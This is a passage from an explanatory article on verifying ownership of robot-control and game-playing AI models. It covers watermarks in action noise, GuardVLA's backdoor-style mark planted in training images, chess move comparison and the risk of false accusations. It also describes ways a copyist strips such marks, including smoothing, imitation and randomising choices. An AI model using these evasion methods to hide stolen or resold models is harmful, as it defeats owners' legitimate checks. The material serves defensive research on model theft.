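Stronger tampering did remove the mark in one case. When π0.5 controlled a single arm, heavy smoothing or jitter brought detection below 20% even with 64 runs, while the robot still completed about 95% of its tasks. A reseller could therefore hide the source of that service with little loss in performance.

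Imitation removed the mark from both models, and the copies' separations of 0.504 and 0.508 were at chance level. As with Colored Noise Coherency, a thief who can edit the files could also avoid the mark by switching to an ordinary random-number generator, so the scheme is mainly useful for detecting resold services.

### Marking the weights

GuardVLA, the May 2026 scheme in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, puts its mark in the model's weights. The owner hides the same six-bit message in every training image through changes too faint to notice. Training on these images leaves a trace in the network's internal signals. To detect the trace, an inspector replaces two parts of the suspect model: the projector, which prepares image information for the language model, and the part that outputs actions. The replacement parts output a probability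 that the model carries the mark.

Across two models and four groups of simulated tasks, the classifier's average confidence that a model was marked was between 99.72% and 100% for marked models and at most 0.60% for unmarked ones. For π0.5, the figures were 99.85% and at most 0.03%. These averages don't show what share of a large set of unmarked models the classifier would wrongly flag.

The mark survived fine-tuning on new tasks. It also survived storing the weights at much lower precision and a deliberate attempt to suppress the detector's response, each of which cut task success from 96.8% to between 86% and 87%. In a test labelled knowledge distillation, the mark survived and success fell only to 93.2%. But the student in that test started as an exact copy of the marked model and trained for 400 steps, so the test shows what happens to the mark when stolen weights are trained further.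 Someone who copies a model by watching its behaviour starts with different weights and may use a network that the inspector's parts don't fit.

GuardVLA can test for stolen model files if the suspect lets an inspector connect new parts to its model. It would need the same access to identify a resold service.

### A mark that imitation preserves

A mark can survive imitation only if it is a repeatable response to something the copyist records. For example, on a day without the van, the delivery robot's owner could have it choose among the three equally short routes using a secret rule based on the parcel's colour. Ten colours allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules, so an unrelated robot is unlikely to follow the same one. A neighbour who films the deliveries and trains a faithful clone would copy the rule without realising.

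A similar variant of the June scheme used a small table of 20, 80 or 160 adjustments to the seed, and the robot's current state determined which one to use. This gave the student a regular pattern to learn, and separation after imitation rose to between 0.74 and 0.87. But the seeds no longer looked like ordinary noise, and a small table can't provide as many distinct keys for different customers.

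Someone who copies an agent and cares only about performance can defeat such a mark by randomising choices that don't affect the return, like which route to take. Further training by trial and error may also change the pattern, because keeping it earns no extra reward.

### Comparing moves in chess

Chess programmers have used behaviour as evidence of copying for years. Around 2010 Don Dailey, himself a chess programmer, released a tool that gives different programs the same several thousand positions, allows a fraction of a second for each, and counts how often they choose the same move. The test requires no watermark or access to files. It can also detect an imitated program, because a faithful clone chooses the same moves as the original.

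It is hard to know how much agreement to expect from unrelated programs. Suppose two programs agree on 60% of 8,000 positions, while unrelated programs agree on 45% on average. The sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference. But both programs may be strong enough to find the same best moves, like the two perfect noughts-and-crosses agents, or their developers may have read the same published ideas or used the same public data. Stockfish's developers, for example, have trained its network on data that the Leela Chess Zero project publishes for others to use.

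A better test gives more weight to moves that independent programs rarely choose. If p is the probability that a copy would match the original in some position, and q is the probability that an independent program would, a match adds ln(p/q) to the evidence for copying. A forced recapture that every program plays adds almost nothing. A matching blunder with p = 0.9 and q = 0.02 adds ln 45, or about 3.8, because a copy is 45 times as likely to make it as an independent program.

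But q is hard to estimate. For example, someone who assumed a q of 0.02 for KataGo's blind spot would have wrongly accused the developers of other Go programs that share it of copying.

Chess organisers have wanted more evidence than matching moves before punishing anyone. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped the program Rybka of its world titles after a panel, relying mainly on comparisons of code, concluded that its author had copied from two other programs, Crafty and Fruit. Comparing code can't settle a case of imitation in the same way, because the clone may contain none of the original's code.

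### The risk of a false accusation

Robot policies can be even harder to tell apart than chess programs. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a fingerprint test that measured how similar other models were to a marked model, with 1 being the marked model's similarity to itself. A fine-tuned copy scored 0.9989, and a clean model that wasn't a copy scored 0.9979, only 0.001 lower. The clean model had learned the same tasks from the same kind of demonstrations, as rival companies' models might if they used public data.

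Chen and colleagues found that similarity distinguished copies from separately trained agents on Cart-Pole. An owner relying on this test should repeat the comparison on the disputed task, using several independently trained policies that perform about as well as the suspected copy.

A watermark with a secret key helps distinguish copying from coincidence. Two good packing robots may move alike without either being a copy, but a robot that isn't a copy should not follow random numbers its maker has never seen. In tests of the June scheme on one model, about one wrong key in 1,000 passed a threshold of 11.8, while the right key scored 38.6 on average. Calibration still matters, because in one of the four combinations, unmarked runs exceeded a nominal 1% threshold 2.4% of the time.

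Detectors that learn to recognise a mark can also produce false positives. Without its special projector, GuardVLA's classifier was 98% confident that an officially released clean model carried the mark. Adding the projector fixed this case, but a court would want results for many more clean models.

Even a similarity test with a low error rate will lead to false accusations if it is run on enough pairs of programs. A tournament with 50 programs has 1,225 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs would flag about 12 even if nobody had copied.

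Similarity also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both learned from a third program. A dishonest accuser could take a competitor's policy, find a mask that fools it, and present the mask as an old fingerprint. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that owners register their policy and fingerprints with a trusted third party, which securely dates them, before any dispute begins. The judge can also train independent policies for the same task and check that the masks don't identify them as copies.
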